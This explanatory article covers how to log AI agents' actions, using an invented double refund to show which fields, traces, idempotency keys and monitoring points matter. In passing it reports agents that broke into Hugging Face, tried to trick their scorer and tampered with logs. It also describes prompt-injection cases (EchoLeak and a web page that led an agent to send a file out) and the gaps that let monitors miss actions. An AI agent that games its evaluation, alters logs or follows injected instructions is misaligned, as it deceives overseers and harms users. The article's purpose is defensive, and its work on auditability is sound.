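# Action logs for AI agents: what to record, how to make the record reliable, and how to give users access

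## What an agent log is and who relies on it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction at each step. Agents write and run code, search the web, buy things and handle customers' complaints. An action log is a stored, time-ordered record of what an agent received, what it did and what it got back. Often nobody watches an agent as it works, and people who weren't watching rely on the log to learn what happened.

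An agent needs a fuller record than a simpler AI system because its failures unfold over many steps. When a program mislabels a photograph, the photograph and the label may be enough to describe the whole event. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's failure as a sequence of reasoning steps, tool uses, reads from stored memory and exchanges with other systems. They add that agents combine tools and data sources while running, so the conditions behind a failure may never have existed during testing. An engineer who wants to recreate those conditions later depends on the record made at the time.

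*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes using such logs to help govern agents. It defines visibility as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how, and it proposes three ways to get that information. Agent identifiers mark a message or request as coming from an agent, and may also identify the particular agent and its user. Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens and can interrupt it. Activity logs keep certain inputs and outputs for later study.

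Monitoring doesn't require a stored log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message without storing the chat. But a monitor catches only what it can recognise immediately, such as a breach of a spending limit. Detecting harm that builds up slowly, or that nobody had thought to look for, requires a log. Toolkits for building agents already recorded some actions in 2024, and the paper argued that records could also serve audits, incident investigations and research. It offered all three measures as options for further study and did not press for immediate adoption, partly because information about an agent can also be information about the person using it.

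### How an agent runs

Most agents today combine a language model with a harness, which some papers call a scaffold. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or pay a refund by itself. To do so, it makes a tool call, which is a request to run a program, query a service or change something outside the model. The harness is the software that passes text to the model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the definition of an agent to a model plus a harness. When something goes wrong, the fault may lie in either part.

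An OpenAI engineer, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, set out the cycle for Codex, the company's agent for writing software. Other agents follow much the same order:

1. A request enters. The harness joins it to other text: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on what the agent may touch, and any earlier conversation. The result is the prompt.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The reply may include a reasoning trace, which is the text the model produces while working out what to do. It also contains either a tool call or a message for the user.
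3. If there is a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until a reply arrives without a tool call.

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the request to the last action. A run can be long; Bolin mentions hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message. Most of what the agent produces may not appear in its final message. For example, Codex can make extensive changes to a user's files and then end with one sentence saying it added a document.

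A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from that. Someone who saved only the last prompt of a long run would therefore have only a condensed account of the early steps.

### Where to record

The harness is the obvious place to record an agent's actions. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on running the same instructions across different models and harnesses, points out that an agent interacts with the outside world only through the harness, which dispatches its calls. The harness can therefore store each prompt before sending it, each reply when it arrives, and each tool call with its result.

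The harness cannot record everything in a run. Codex's harness, for example, sends its material to OpenAI's server, which arranges the final prompt and adds the system message. The server returns the model's reasoning as a summary and a block of encrypted text that the server can decrypt. The company that runs the model can thus record things that a harness on the user's own machine cannot. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found a similar difficulty in tests of agents, where reconstructing the exact text the agent saw can take real work because the instructions come partly from the test, partly from the harness and partly from the model's supplier.

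The organisation that runs a tool can also keep records of an agent's tool calls. A payment service, for example, can record how it handled a refund request, but not the conversation that led to it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) also want developers to record a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart, because the agent's own log can miss relevant facts. If an agent works through a web browser and its log consists of screenshots, they may not show that somebody accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

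### A refund paid twice

Suppose a shop has charged a customer twice for one $80 purchase, and the customer asks the shop's agent to refund the duplicate charge. The agent sends the payment service a refund request for $80, but the request times out without a reply. The agent tries again and receives a confirmation. Both requests went through, so the customer receives $160 and the shop loses $80.

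The case is invented but plausible. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues list include cases where agents under test refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

Most shops would already have an ordinary application log. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a log as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks". In this case, the log would show two refund requests with their times and amounts, a timeout error beside the first and a success code beside the second. A reader could tell from these entries that a program ran and sent two requests, but not whether the first refund failed, since a timeout means only that no answer came in time.

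It also doesn't identify which part of the agent repeated the call. The model may have received the error and requested a second refund, or the harness may have resent the first request by itself. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists retry logic, which reruns a step after a temporary fault, as one part of a harness. If the model repeated the call, the shop might change the model's instructions or have the tool return a clearer error; if the retry logic did, a programmer has to correct its code. In that case, the model may never have received the first error, and a transcript of its replies would contain only one refund request.

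Performance telemetry, the measurements that engineers collect on speed and cost, would help still less. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, lists measures such as the delay before the first piece of text appears, the amount of text processed, and the number of turns and tool calls. The run with the double refund would look slightly slow but successful on these measures.

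The chat history would record only what was said: the customer's complaint and the agent's assurance that the refund was on its way. Anthropic gives the example of an AI travel agent that writes "Your flight has been booked" at the end of a test, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the outcome from the transcript, which is its term for the complete record of a test, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. An action log is similar to a transcript but also covers agents working for real customers. Like a transcript, it may need to be checked against what actually happened, which in the refund case means checking the payment service's ledger.

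### Four readers

The customer is the user, the person who gives the agent its instructions. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use. The developer built the model or the harness, and a system may have more than one developer. A developer that supplies the system to others is also its provider. An outside investigator might be a regulator, an expert for a court or an independent researcher.

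Customers mostly want to know what happened to their money, and whether anyone will ask for some of it back. A shop has to decide whether the agent should keep paying refunds, and a good test score is a poor basis for that decision. Kirgis and colleagues studied a test in which a simulated airline customer bargains with an agent, and looked at the tasks where the customer was told to push for exceptions to company policy. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had similar reliability scores, but in the logs GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

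Developers read logs to find faults, including faults in their own measurements. In the same airline test, Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to find errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Once they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Nobody could have learned from the original scores alone that they understated the agents' performance.

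Incidents are hardest to investigate from outside, because developers and deployers hold most of the evidence. Public databases of AI incidents draw on news stories and voluntary reports, and Ezell and colleagues found that these databases lack activity logs. They give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could cause it to reveal private data when an email contained hidden instructions. They could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but an outsider cannot judge whether the fix addressed the cause without the logs.

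Access to logs may not be enough for a serious inquiry. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wants independent researchers in such cases to have complete transcripts or environments. METR also wants them to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data.

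### Five questions

These readers want different things from the same run. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an incident report may be used to reproduce the incident, support an audit, settle liability or provide evidence in court, and that its precise goal remains undefined. Still, five questions cover most of what people want to learn from a log.

| Question | In the refund case | Where to look |
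|---|---|---|
| What was done? | How many refund requests did the agent send, and for how much? | Tool calls and their results |
| On whose authority? | Had the shop allowed the agent to pay refunds without a person's approval? | Instructions, permissions and approvals |
| Why? | Did the model request the second refund, or did the harness resend the first? | The prompt, the reasoning trace and the harness's own records |
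| With what effect? | How much money reached the customer? | The payment service's ledger |
| Can the record be believed? | Could anyone have changed or left out an entry? | A second account from someone who does not control the first |

Authority is easy to trace when one customer deals with one agent, but harder to trace when that agent starts other agents to do parts of a task, as Chan and colleagues expected agents to do. The investigator then has to follow a delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which authority for an action passed. If the log records only the last agent in the chain, the investigator can't use it to identify the person who allowed the payment.

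A reasoning trace is often the best available evidence of why an agent acted, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that led to the action. In the refund case, the trace might include a plausible sentence about the timeout that had little to do with what led to the second request.

Readers also need to be able to believe the log, and a shop that faces a claim for damages has an obvious motive to alter its records. The agent may threaten them too. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, examined how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored their test, and that their attempts included tampering with logs.

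## Deciding what each log entry must contain

Each log entry is a set of fields, such as the time, the tool and the amount. The choice of fields determines which questions a reader can answer later, because nobody can recover a value that the harness never stored. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends named fields in a fixed format, on the ground that free-text logs seem useful at first but are hard to search at scale.

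Most fields in a log entry fall into six groups: identity, authority, input, action, result, and time and order. A seventh group, reasoning, is the hardest to record and to trust.

### Who acted, and on whose authority

Identity fields tie an entry to one agent and one run. They include the versions of the model, the harness and the standing instructions, because a change to any of these can change what the agent does. Ezell and colleagues give two examples from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model became overly flattering. In May, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. If the logs contained only the product's name, an investigator could not separate the conversations before either change from those after it.

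The run needs an identifier too. If another agent started the run, the entry also needs the parent run's identifier. Without it, a reader with complete logs from both agents still cannot tell which conversation led to which refund. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods widely capture individual model and tool calls, but capture exchanges between agents less consistently. It also points out that recording both ends of an exchange isn't enough if nothing connects them. Whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents is best placed to pass the identifiers along.

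Authority fields record the user, the delegation chain, the permissions in force and any human approval. The entry should contain the permission as it stood when the agent acted, since a link to the shop's current settings will mislead readers once somebody edits them. It should also keep the exact wording, because a rule that lets the agent pay "up to $100 per refund" allows two $80 refunds on the same order, while "up to $100 per order" does not. If a person approved the action, the entry should record who approved it, when, and what they were shown, so that readers can tell whether the approval covered one $80 refund or both.

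Ezell and colleagues also want developers to record how the agent accessed a tool, whether with the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself. The log should not contain the password or key itself, and AWS lists logging credentials as a common mistake.

An agent's permissions can change during a run. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). The trade publication TechInformed reports that the guidance calls for logging changes of identity and privilege. A log that follows the guidance would include an entry when an agent gains a new permission halfway through a task.

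### What the agent received, did and got back

Input fields contain the model's instructions, any text it retrieved, and any memories it read, which are notes an agent saved in an earlier run. Each needs its source recorded, because once the harness has joined everything into one prompt, a command hidden in an email can look much like a request from the user. The source of a memory is the run that saved it, which matters because a wrong note about the shop's refund policy may cause trouble weeks later, in a conversation with a different customer.

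Action fields should record the tool, its version, the exact arguments (the values sent with the call), and whether the model or the harness started the call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a shared set of names for log fields, gives an example where an agent looks up the weather in Paris. The request and the reply carry the same call identifier, so a reader can match them even if other calls came in between.

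The result needs at least three fields: the value the tool returned, any error, and the change observed in the world. Sometimes it needs a fourth for what the agent received, because the harness may not pass on everything the tool returned. Ezell and colleagues describe a software agent that fails to correct a bug because it does not receive all the error messages. If the log recorded only the tool's output, a reader would think the agent had ignored the messages it never received.

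An action's effect may be unknown when the harness writes the entry. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work. In 25,930 test episodes, the simulation interrupted some calls and compared the agent's actions with a ledger of what had taken effect. A timeout looks the same to an agent whether the service never carried out the request, carried it out and lost the reply, or is still working on it. The effect field therefore needs to allow "unknown", and the log needs a way to add the actual effect later.

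Checking whether an action went through before retrying it only partly prevents duplicates. The strongest models, when instructed to act exactly once, repeated a completed action in only 0.5% of episodes where a lookup could reveal what had happened. They produced a duplicate in 56% of episodes where the first request was still on its way and the lookup found nothing.

Li also proves that checking alone cannot rule out duplicates without a known limit on how long a request may take. Suppose that an agent always finishes the task within a time *T* of the timeout if the first request was lost, and that new records take a time *λ* to appear in a lookup. If the request was only delayed, and takes effect more than *T* + *λ* after the timeout, everything the agent receives until it retries is the same as if the request had been lost. It therefore retries, and the action happens twice. The agent's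 log is the same in both cases up to the retry, so only a later entry can show whether the first request was lost or delayed.

Time fields should show when the harness sent a call, when it stopped waiting and, if the service provides it, when the action took effect. Some of Li's simulated services took two or three minutes to show a new record, so an entry that reads "no refund found" at 14:02 may be correct even if the refund appears at 14:04. Clocks on different machines can show different times, so each entry in a run should also have a sequence number.

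### Published lists compared

Lists of what to record differ with their purpose. Ezell and colleagues' list is for incident investigators and includes seven kinds of activity-log information, four kinds of system information and seven kinds of tool information. Wang and colleagues compare logging methods using ten criteria, of which three concern where a method records, five concern what it records and two concern how it records. AWS lists seven standard fields for everyday operation.

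| Group | Ezell and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model and system version, settings, session and component identifiers | Execution context: the agents involved, their relations and their states | Agent, session and trace identifiers |
| Authority | User identifiers, access requirements for tools | Permission information | Not listed |
| Input | Standing instructions, user prompts, external information | Inputs, under "input and result" | Not listed |
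| Action | Responses and actions, tool name and version, what the tool can do | Tool arguments, under "input and result" | Operation type |
| Result | Tool errors and limits, tool state, stored data | Results, under "input and result" | Outcome |
| Time and order | Timestamps | Runtime metadata: times, delays, text processed, cost | Timestamp |
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces | Plans and reasons that the agent makes explicit | Decision rationale |
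| Place and method | A log for each part of the harness | Whole run, single calls, messages between agents; capture inside the agent's software or at its boundary | Not listed |
| Kept beside the log | System documents, change logs, code, access to the model, tool guides | Not listed | Not listed |

Ezell and colleagues' list is so much longer than the others for the reason given in the last row. Each entry need only include the harness's version number, not a copy of its code, as long as the developer keeps the matching code and change log.

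AWS's seven fields are a minimal starting set. A harness could fill in all seven for both refund calls, recording "refund" as the operation type and "success" as the outcome, and still produce entries that are nearly useless to the shop because they omit the amount, the order number and the permission.

Wang and colleagues applied their criteria to 16 logging methods and found that the methods commonly recorded inputs, outputs and timings, but recorded reasoning and permissions much less often. In their discussion, they name two methods that record reasoning. *AgentTrace* (2026) links an agent's reasoning steps and plans to its actions and inputs, and a method by Vispute and colleagues stores intentions, observations, evidence and changes of plan at each step. They name three other methods, by the teams of Mishra, Pathak and Kaptein, that record permission information. Kaptein's is a marginal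 case because the survey describes it as storing identities and the path of a run, so that software can check actions against set policies, and the survey's definition excludes methods that store only identities and relations.

This gap exists because a harness can copy prompts and replies as they pass through it, but somebody has to attach a permission to the action it governs. If the log omits the permission, analysts can only infer it. Wang and colleagues describe a tool called Watson, which reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, and they note that the reconstruction is less direct evidence than anything the agent produced. The problem is worse for permissions, because a good guess about what the shop would have allowed is not evidence that the shop allowed it.

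### The double refund in six entries

Some payment tools would not let an agent refund the same purchase twice. In Li's simulated billing service, for example, repeating a refund has no further effect. But suppose the shop's tool takes an order number and an amount, and both of the customer's $80 charges belong to order 5521. The customer has paid $160 on that order, so the tool accepts two partial refunds of $80.

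All six entries have the same identity and authority fields. The run is number 7f31 and has no parent. The agent is version 2.4, with a named model version, harness version 3.1 and version 18 of the shop's instructions. The user is logged in as customer 20518. The agent may issue refunds of up to $100 each without a person's approval.

| No. | Time | Event | Operation and call | Content | Result and effect |
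|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05 | Customer's message arrives | None yet | Customer reports paying twice for order 5521 | None |
| 2 | 14:02:11 | Model requests a refund | Operation R1, call A | Order 5521, $80.00, key k-41 | Permission check: allowed |
| 3 | 14:02:41 | Call A ends | Operation R1, call A | No reply | Error: timeout after 30 seconds. Effect: unknown |
| 4 | 14:02:49 | Model requests a refund | Operation R1, call B, retry of A | Order 5521, $80.00, key k-77 | Permission check: allowed |
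| 5 | 14:02:50 | Call B ends | Operation R1, call B | Refund 902, $80.00, pending | Success. Effect: not yet confirmed |
| 6 | 14:09:30 | Notice from payment service | Operation R1, calls A and B | Refund 901 from call A, refund 902 from call B | Both refunds succeeded, $160.00 in total |

The harness would also log the agent's closing message to the customer, but this would add little here because Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

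The error field in entry 3 records the timeout. The effect field is just as important, because a timeout doesn't show whether the call took effect, so a harness that wrote "failed" there would be recording a guess. The operation number, R1, shows that both calls belong to the same request. Matching amounts and order numbers would not prove this, since a shop may owe a customer two refunds of the same amount on one order.

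Entries 2 and 4 also show the immediate fault. An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request, and a service that supports such keys carries out at most one request per key. The agent used k-41 for call A and k-77 for call B, so the payment service treated them as separate refunds. When every action in Li's tests accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For every remaining duplicate, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying.

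It is tempting to let the key double as the operation number, but the two can come apart. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, its content and a block of time:

*k* = hash(agent, action type, content, time block)

The method sends the same key with every attempt. If a programmer recomputed the key each time from the request details and the current 30-second block, the calls at 14:02:11 and 14:02:49 would get different keys. Two separate refunds of the same amount within one block would get the same key, and the service would drop one of them. Keys also expire. *Advanced error handling*, a programmers' guide from the payment company Stripe, explains that Stripe keeps a key for at least 24 hours and that a request reusing a removed key may run as a new one. An operation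 number in the log remains valid for as long as the log is kept.

When a sender reuses a valid key, Stripe returns the original reply and marks it as a replay. The log should keep that marker because, without it, a reader who finds two successful replies may count one refund as two.

"Success" in entry 5 means that the payment service accepted the request. The refund may still be pending, and Stripe's *Adds a field explaining why refunds are pending* (2025) lists three reasons: Stripe is processing it, the shop's balance is too low, or the original payment hasn't settled. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the customer's bank may also return a refund it can't process, for instance because the account has closed, and the return can take up to 30 days. The log may therefore need another entry for the same run a month later.

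An error can also mislead, because the operation may have taken effect anyway. Stripe therefore tells programmers to treat the outcome of a general server error as undetermined. If Stripe later repairs the operation, a retry with the same key still returns the old error for as long as Stripe retains it, so the shop has to look up the refund or wait for a notice like the one in entry 6. Stripe recommends attaching the shop's own identifier to each request so that the shop can match such notices to its records. Entry 6 uses that identifier to connect refund 901 to call A.

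A log of only the agent's calls and the replies to them can show no sign of a problem when one has occurred. Li's simulation sometimes delivered a single request twice, so the agent made one call and received one success but caused two effects. Among the strongest models, 74% of such episodes ended in a duplicate.

### Full content, references or summaries

Each field can hold the full content, a reference to content stored elsewhere, or a summary. Full content lets an investigator see exactly what the model received, but it takes a lot of space because the prompt grows at every step. If each step adds 1,000 words, storing the whole prompt at each of 100 steps takes about five million words, although the run produced only 100,000.

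To avoid repetition, the harness can store each piece of text once and have the log entry list references to the pieces in order. The entry can also include a hash, a short code computed from the text that will no longer match if somebody alters the text. But a reference is useless once someone deletes the stored text, and a link to a live web page shows only the page's current contents. For a tool's public documentation, Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident.

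Summaries are short and easy to read, but they lose the exact words, and their quality depends on the person or program that wrote them. "Refunded the duplicate charge after a temporary error" is a fair summary of entries 1 to 5, but it omits the fact that the effect of call A is unknown, which is central to the case. Wang and colleagues describe FOAP, a system that uses a language model to convert varied log events into a standard form. FOAP also keeps the raw events, which is prudent because its conversions succeeded less often as the events became more varied.

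Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default, at least for an initial period. OpenTelemetry's conventions, by contrast, make message text and standing instructions optional fields that a team has to turn on. *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also defines an optional event that can store them separately from the main record. Privacy, size and speed are good reasons to leave them off. However, a team that keeps the default settings may find after an incident that it recorded the timings but not the conversation.

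For the refund agent, a mix of full values, references and summaries would work well. The log should hold amounts, order numbers, keys, permissions and errors in full, because they take up little room and most disputes will depend on them. It can store references to long instructions and retrieved documents. Summaries help people find the right entry, provided that the original is still available when they find it.

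### Refusals, failures and blocked actions

AWS warns against logging only errors, as some teams do, because nobody can reconstruct the full sequence of actions from errors alone. Logging only successes is no better. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a record of the actions an agent attempted as well as those it completed, along with error codes and the output of any filters that blocked an action.

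Suppose the agent tries to refund $500 and the harness blocks the payment because the limit is $100. The payment service's ledger will have no record of the attempt, since no money moved. If the agent then makes five refunds of $100, each one is within the limit and looks ordinary by itself. The blocked attempt makes them suspicious, because they total the same $500.

Failures can also explain odd behaviour. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that normally consults a customer's order history. When the order system limits the number of requests, the agent cannot reach the history and gives generic advice instead. Without a log entry for the failed lookup, a developer might spend days adjusting the model.

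When an action is stopped, the entry should record who or what stopped it. The model may have declined, the harness may have blocked the call, a person may have refused approval, or the tool may have rejected the request. These cases need different fixes, and in some of them the action may still have had an effect. Stripe rejects a request with an invalid key before it starts the operation, but after a server error the operation may already have started.

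The log should record each retry separately, even when the model didn't initiate it. Stripe's library can resend a request automatically, so with a limit of two retries, a single tool call may become three requests. In Li's tests, hidden retries like these cut the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. The log should also keep actions that were later reversed. Li counts a duplicate charge as a duplicate even after a refund. Similarly, if the shop recovers its $80, the log should contain one entry for the overpayment and another for the recovery.

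TechInformed reports that the agencies' guidance recommends holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a human reviewer approves it. Each request needs its own log entry, whether or not the reviewer approves it.

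## Recording events while the agent runs

The harness can write most log entries, but a developer can also record events outside it, at a boundary the agent's traffic must cross. Wang and colleagues found that most logging methods put code inside the agent's software, a smaller group records at a boundary, and only a few do both.

### Code inside the harness

Developers can add logging code in three ways. A wrapper surrounds a function and runs extra code before and after it. A callback is a function that the harness calls when something happens, such as when a reply arrives. A hook is a point where the harness can run somebody else's code, which helps when a developer can't change the harness.

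In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) sketches an audit wrapper that a developer can attach to any function. The wrapper writes one entry before the function runs and another when it finishes or fails. Yu's sample entry holds the time, session, function name and phase, but no call identifier.

Hooks give less access than source code. In *LogAct*, Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) connected their log to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Because its source was closed, they used hooks to log each action and wait for approval before it ran, which they call a bare minimum integration. When they had a harness's source code, they could record every type of entry they wanted.

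Code inside the harness can record the prompt, the permission and the source of a retry, but it misses what other programs do after the agent starts them. For example, if the agent runs a script that sends a file to another machine, the harness logs the command and its output, but not the transfer.

The harness can also misreport how a call ended. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) describes testing his own harness with a command limited to three seconds. The harness reported a timeout, but the command kept running and completed its action.

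### Recording at a boundary

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools. *GatewayBench* (2026) describes an MCP gateway as the single endpoint between an agent and the servers that offer tools. A gateway can log the content of every call that passes through it, but it can't log anything the agent does by another route.

A network proxy, which relays a machine's traffic, covers more routes. The proxy in *AgentBouncer* (2026) decrypts web traffic, so it can read the address and body of each request. For other connections, it can read only the destination. A proxy in front of the shop's refund agent could have recorded both refund requests and their keys, even if the harness's retry logic had sent the second one automatically. Network records can also expose a tool that contains malicious code. *ShieldNet* (2026) detects such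 tools from their traffic because their inputs and outputs can look normal.

Recording at the level of the operating system captures the widest range of actions. A program must make a system call, a request to the operating system's core (the kernel), to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine. *guardscope* (2026) compared monitoring points across 15 routes that an agent's action can take, and found that a monitor in the kernel covers 13 of them unconditionally. A kernel monitor misses tools that run inside the agent's own process, and it catches jobs handed to a background service only if it monitors the right kernel events.

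A kernel record of system calls can show that a program opened a file, but not which tool call or user request led to it. It also includes events from unrelated programs.

| Where to record | What it captures in the refund case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Prompt, permission, both calls, source of the retry | What other programs do after the agent starts them |
| Tool gateway | Content of both calls, if they go through the gateway | Reasoning, and actions by any other route |
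| Network proxy | Both requests, with amounts and keys | Permission, reasoning, and traffic it can't decrypt |
| Operating system | Which program connected to the payment service, and when | Amount, order number, tool call and session |

None of these can record what happens inside the payment service.

### AgentSight

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combined the operating system's record with the agent's conversation with its model, without changing the harness. Their tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. It works in four steps:

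1. One eBPF program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's traffic. It copies prompts before encryption and replies after decryption.
2. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections. It follows every process that the agent starts, and every process that those start in turn, and filters out the rest.
3. A program outside the kernel joins the two streams using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply, and whether a file name, address or command from the reply appears in the system call.
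4. A second language model reads the joined record and looks for suspicious behaviour.

In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a programming agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37, and linked the page visit to the file transfer.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slows an agent by running three programming tasks three times each, with and without it. With AgentSight, studying a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% and compiling 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with similar tasks, a newer version of Claude Code and five runs of each, and found increases of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. An overhead of a few percent therefore seems right, but we can't conclude much from the differences between tasks, because the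 4.9% increase was only 1.1 seconds and a model's response time can easily vary by that much.

AgentSight's matching fails when an action happens much later. Bao and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs a malicious job to run every hour. By the time the job runs, the agent has exited and the time window has long since closed. The system's scheduler starts the process, so it doesn't descend from the agent.

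AgentLoupe instead gives each model exchange a label and copies the label to the processes, files and connections that the agent's actions affect. When the scheduler opens the script, the label passes to the new process. Labeling added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time. Bao and colleagues haven't yet measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread where they should.

### Spans and traces

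Entries from different programs need shared identifiers before anyone can assemble them. Engineers solved much of this problem before agents existed, with a method called distributed tracing. *Backstitch* (2026), a paper on tracing requests through large systems, compares the central identifier to a parcel's tracking number. The process works like this:

1. When a request arrives, the first program creates a trace identifier for the whole task. It also opens a span, which is the record of one operation and has its own identifier.
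2. Each further operation gets a new span. The span carries the same trace identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it.
3. When one program calls another, it sends the trace identifier and its current span identifier along with the request. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, sets the format so that software from different suppliers can read it.
4. The receiving program opens its own span, with the caller's span as the parent.
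5. Later, a reader collects every span that has the trace identifier and uses the parent references to arrange them in a tree.

Suppose the shop's main agent hands refunds to a second agent that deals only with payments. The trace might look like this, with short numbers in place of the long identifiers that real systems use:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Answer the customer's message | Main agent |
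| 2 | 1 | Ask the model what to do | Main agent |
| 3 | 1 | Hand the refund to the payments agent | Main agent |
| 4 | 3 | Run the payments agent | Payments agent |
| 5 | 4 | Refund call A | Payments agent |
| 6 | 4 | Refund call B | Payments agent |
| 7 | 5 | Process refund 901 | Payment service |
| 8 | 6 | Process refund 902 | Payment service |

The tree helps show what repeated the refund. Here, calls A and B are separate tool calls under span 4. If the retry logic had resent call A, both requests could appear under span 5.

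A trace does not show which delegation authorised the work it records. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that one delegation can produce several traces, and one trace can contain work under several delegations. The shop may authorise small refunds once and then receive hundreds of requests, each with its own trace. Entries therefore need a delegation identifier as well as a trace identifier. The paper also advises against sending sensitive data with the tracing identifiers and suggests sending a reference to a protected store instead.

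### Where the chain breaks between organisations

A trace breaks wherever a program doesn't pass on the identifiers. Readers can still try to match records by time and content, but *ExecWeave* (2026), a system that joins records from several layers of software, treats such matches as weaker evidence than a shared identifier. Within one company, a developer can usually fix the program that dropped the identifier.

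When a trace involves more than one company, the obstacle is often access to the other company's records. The payment service might ignore the shop's trace identifier and start its own trace, or it might record spans 7 and 8 correctly but keep them private. The shop would then have only spans 1 to 6, and would have to use refund numbers and its own request identifiers to connect them to the payments.

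Actions are harder still to trace when a task passes through several organisations. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes an assistant that hands part of a task to a separate letting agency's agent, and notes that shared visibility ends at the company boundary. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an agent's actions may cross four or five trust boundaries, and no single organisation can assemble a record of the whole chain. The paper lists shared identifiers across organisations as one building block of a solution, but says that nobody has yet combined the blocks into a workable specification.

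Li and Xia (2026) propose a partial remedy in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*. Each organisation would add statements under its own name to a fixed description of the task. These would cover, for example, the authority it gave and the decisions it made. The payment service could then tell the shop what it did with each request without exposing its internal logs.

### Writing the intention before acting

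Databases commonly log a change before making it so that they can recover after a crash. An agent's harness can likewise record each action before carrying it out, then record the result. Joshi requires the harness to log any call with side effects before the tool starts, and to log each result before showing it to anyone.

Suppose the shop's harness crashes at 14:02:20, while it waits for a reply to refund call A. If it logs calls only when they end, its log contains only the customer's message, and the restarted agent will probably request a refund again with a new key. If it logs calls before sending them, the restarted harness finds entry 2, with key k-41 and no result. Joshi's harness would tell the model that the outcome is unknown and to check before repeating the call. The harness could also resend the request with k-41, and the payment service would pay at most once while the key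 remained valid.

The same record can help after an ordinary timeout. In the original example, entry 2 was already in the log when the agent sent call B, but nothing checked the log, so the customer still received $160. To prevent the duplicate, the harness would have to find that operation R1 had an unknown outcome and reject any new refund request for R1 that used a different key.

LogAct makes the log part of the control system. A separate program carries out an action only after the log contains both the intended action and an approval. If that program restarts, it logs the restart instead of repeating the last action. The model then proposes steps to find out what happened, and those steps also need approval.

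Some uncertainty remains because acting and recording the result are two operations. *L3M* (2026), which describes another harness design, acknowledges that a crash can happen between them. A crash can also happen after the harness records the intention but before it sends the call. Joshi's harness labels such a call "unknown", although the correct label is "not run". This is the safer mistake, since the shop then has to look up what happened, whereas a wrong "not run" could cost it $80.

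### When storage is slow or unavailable

A harness can treat an entry as written at any of three points. Adding the entry to a queue in memory takes almost no time, but the entry is lost if the harness crashes. An entry handed to the operating system survives a harness crash, but may not survive a power failure. Forcing the entry onto the disk protects against both and takes longest. Joshi's harness uses the second option.

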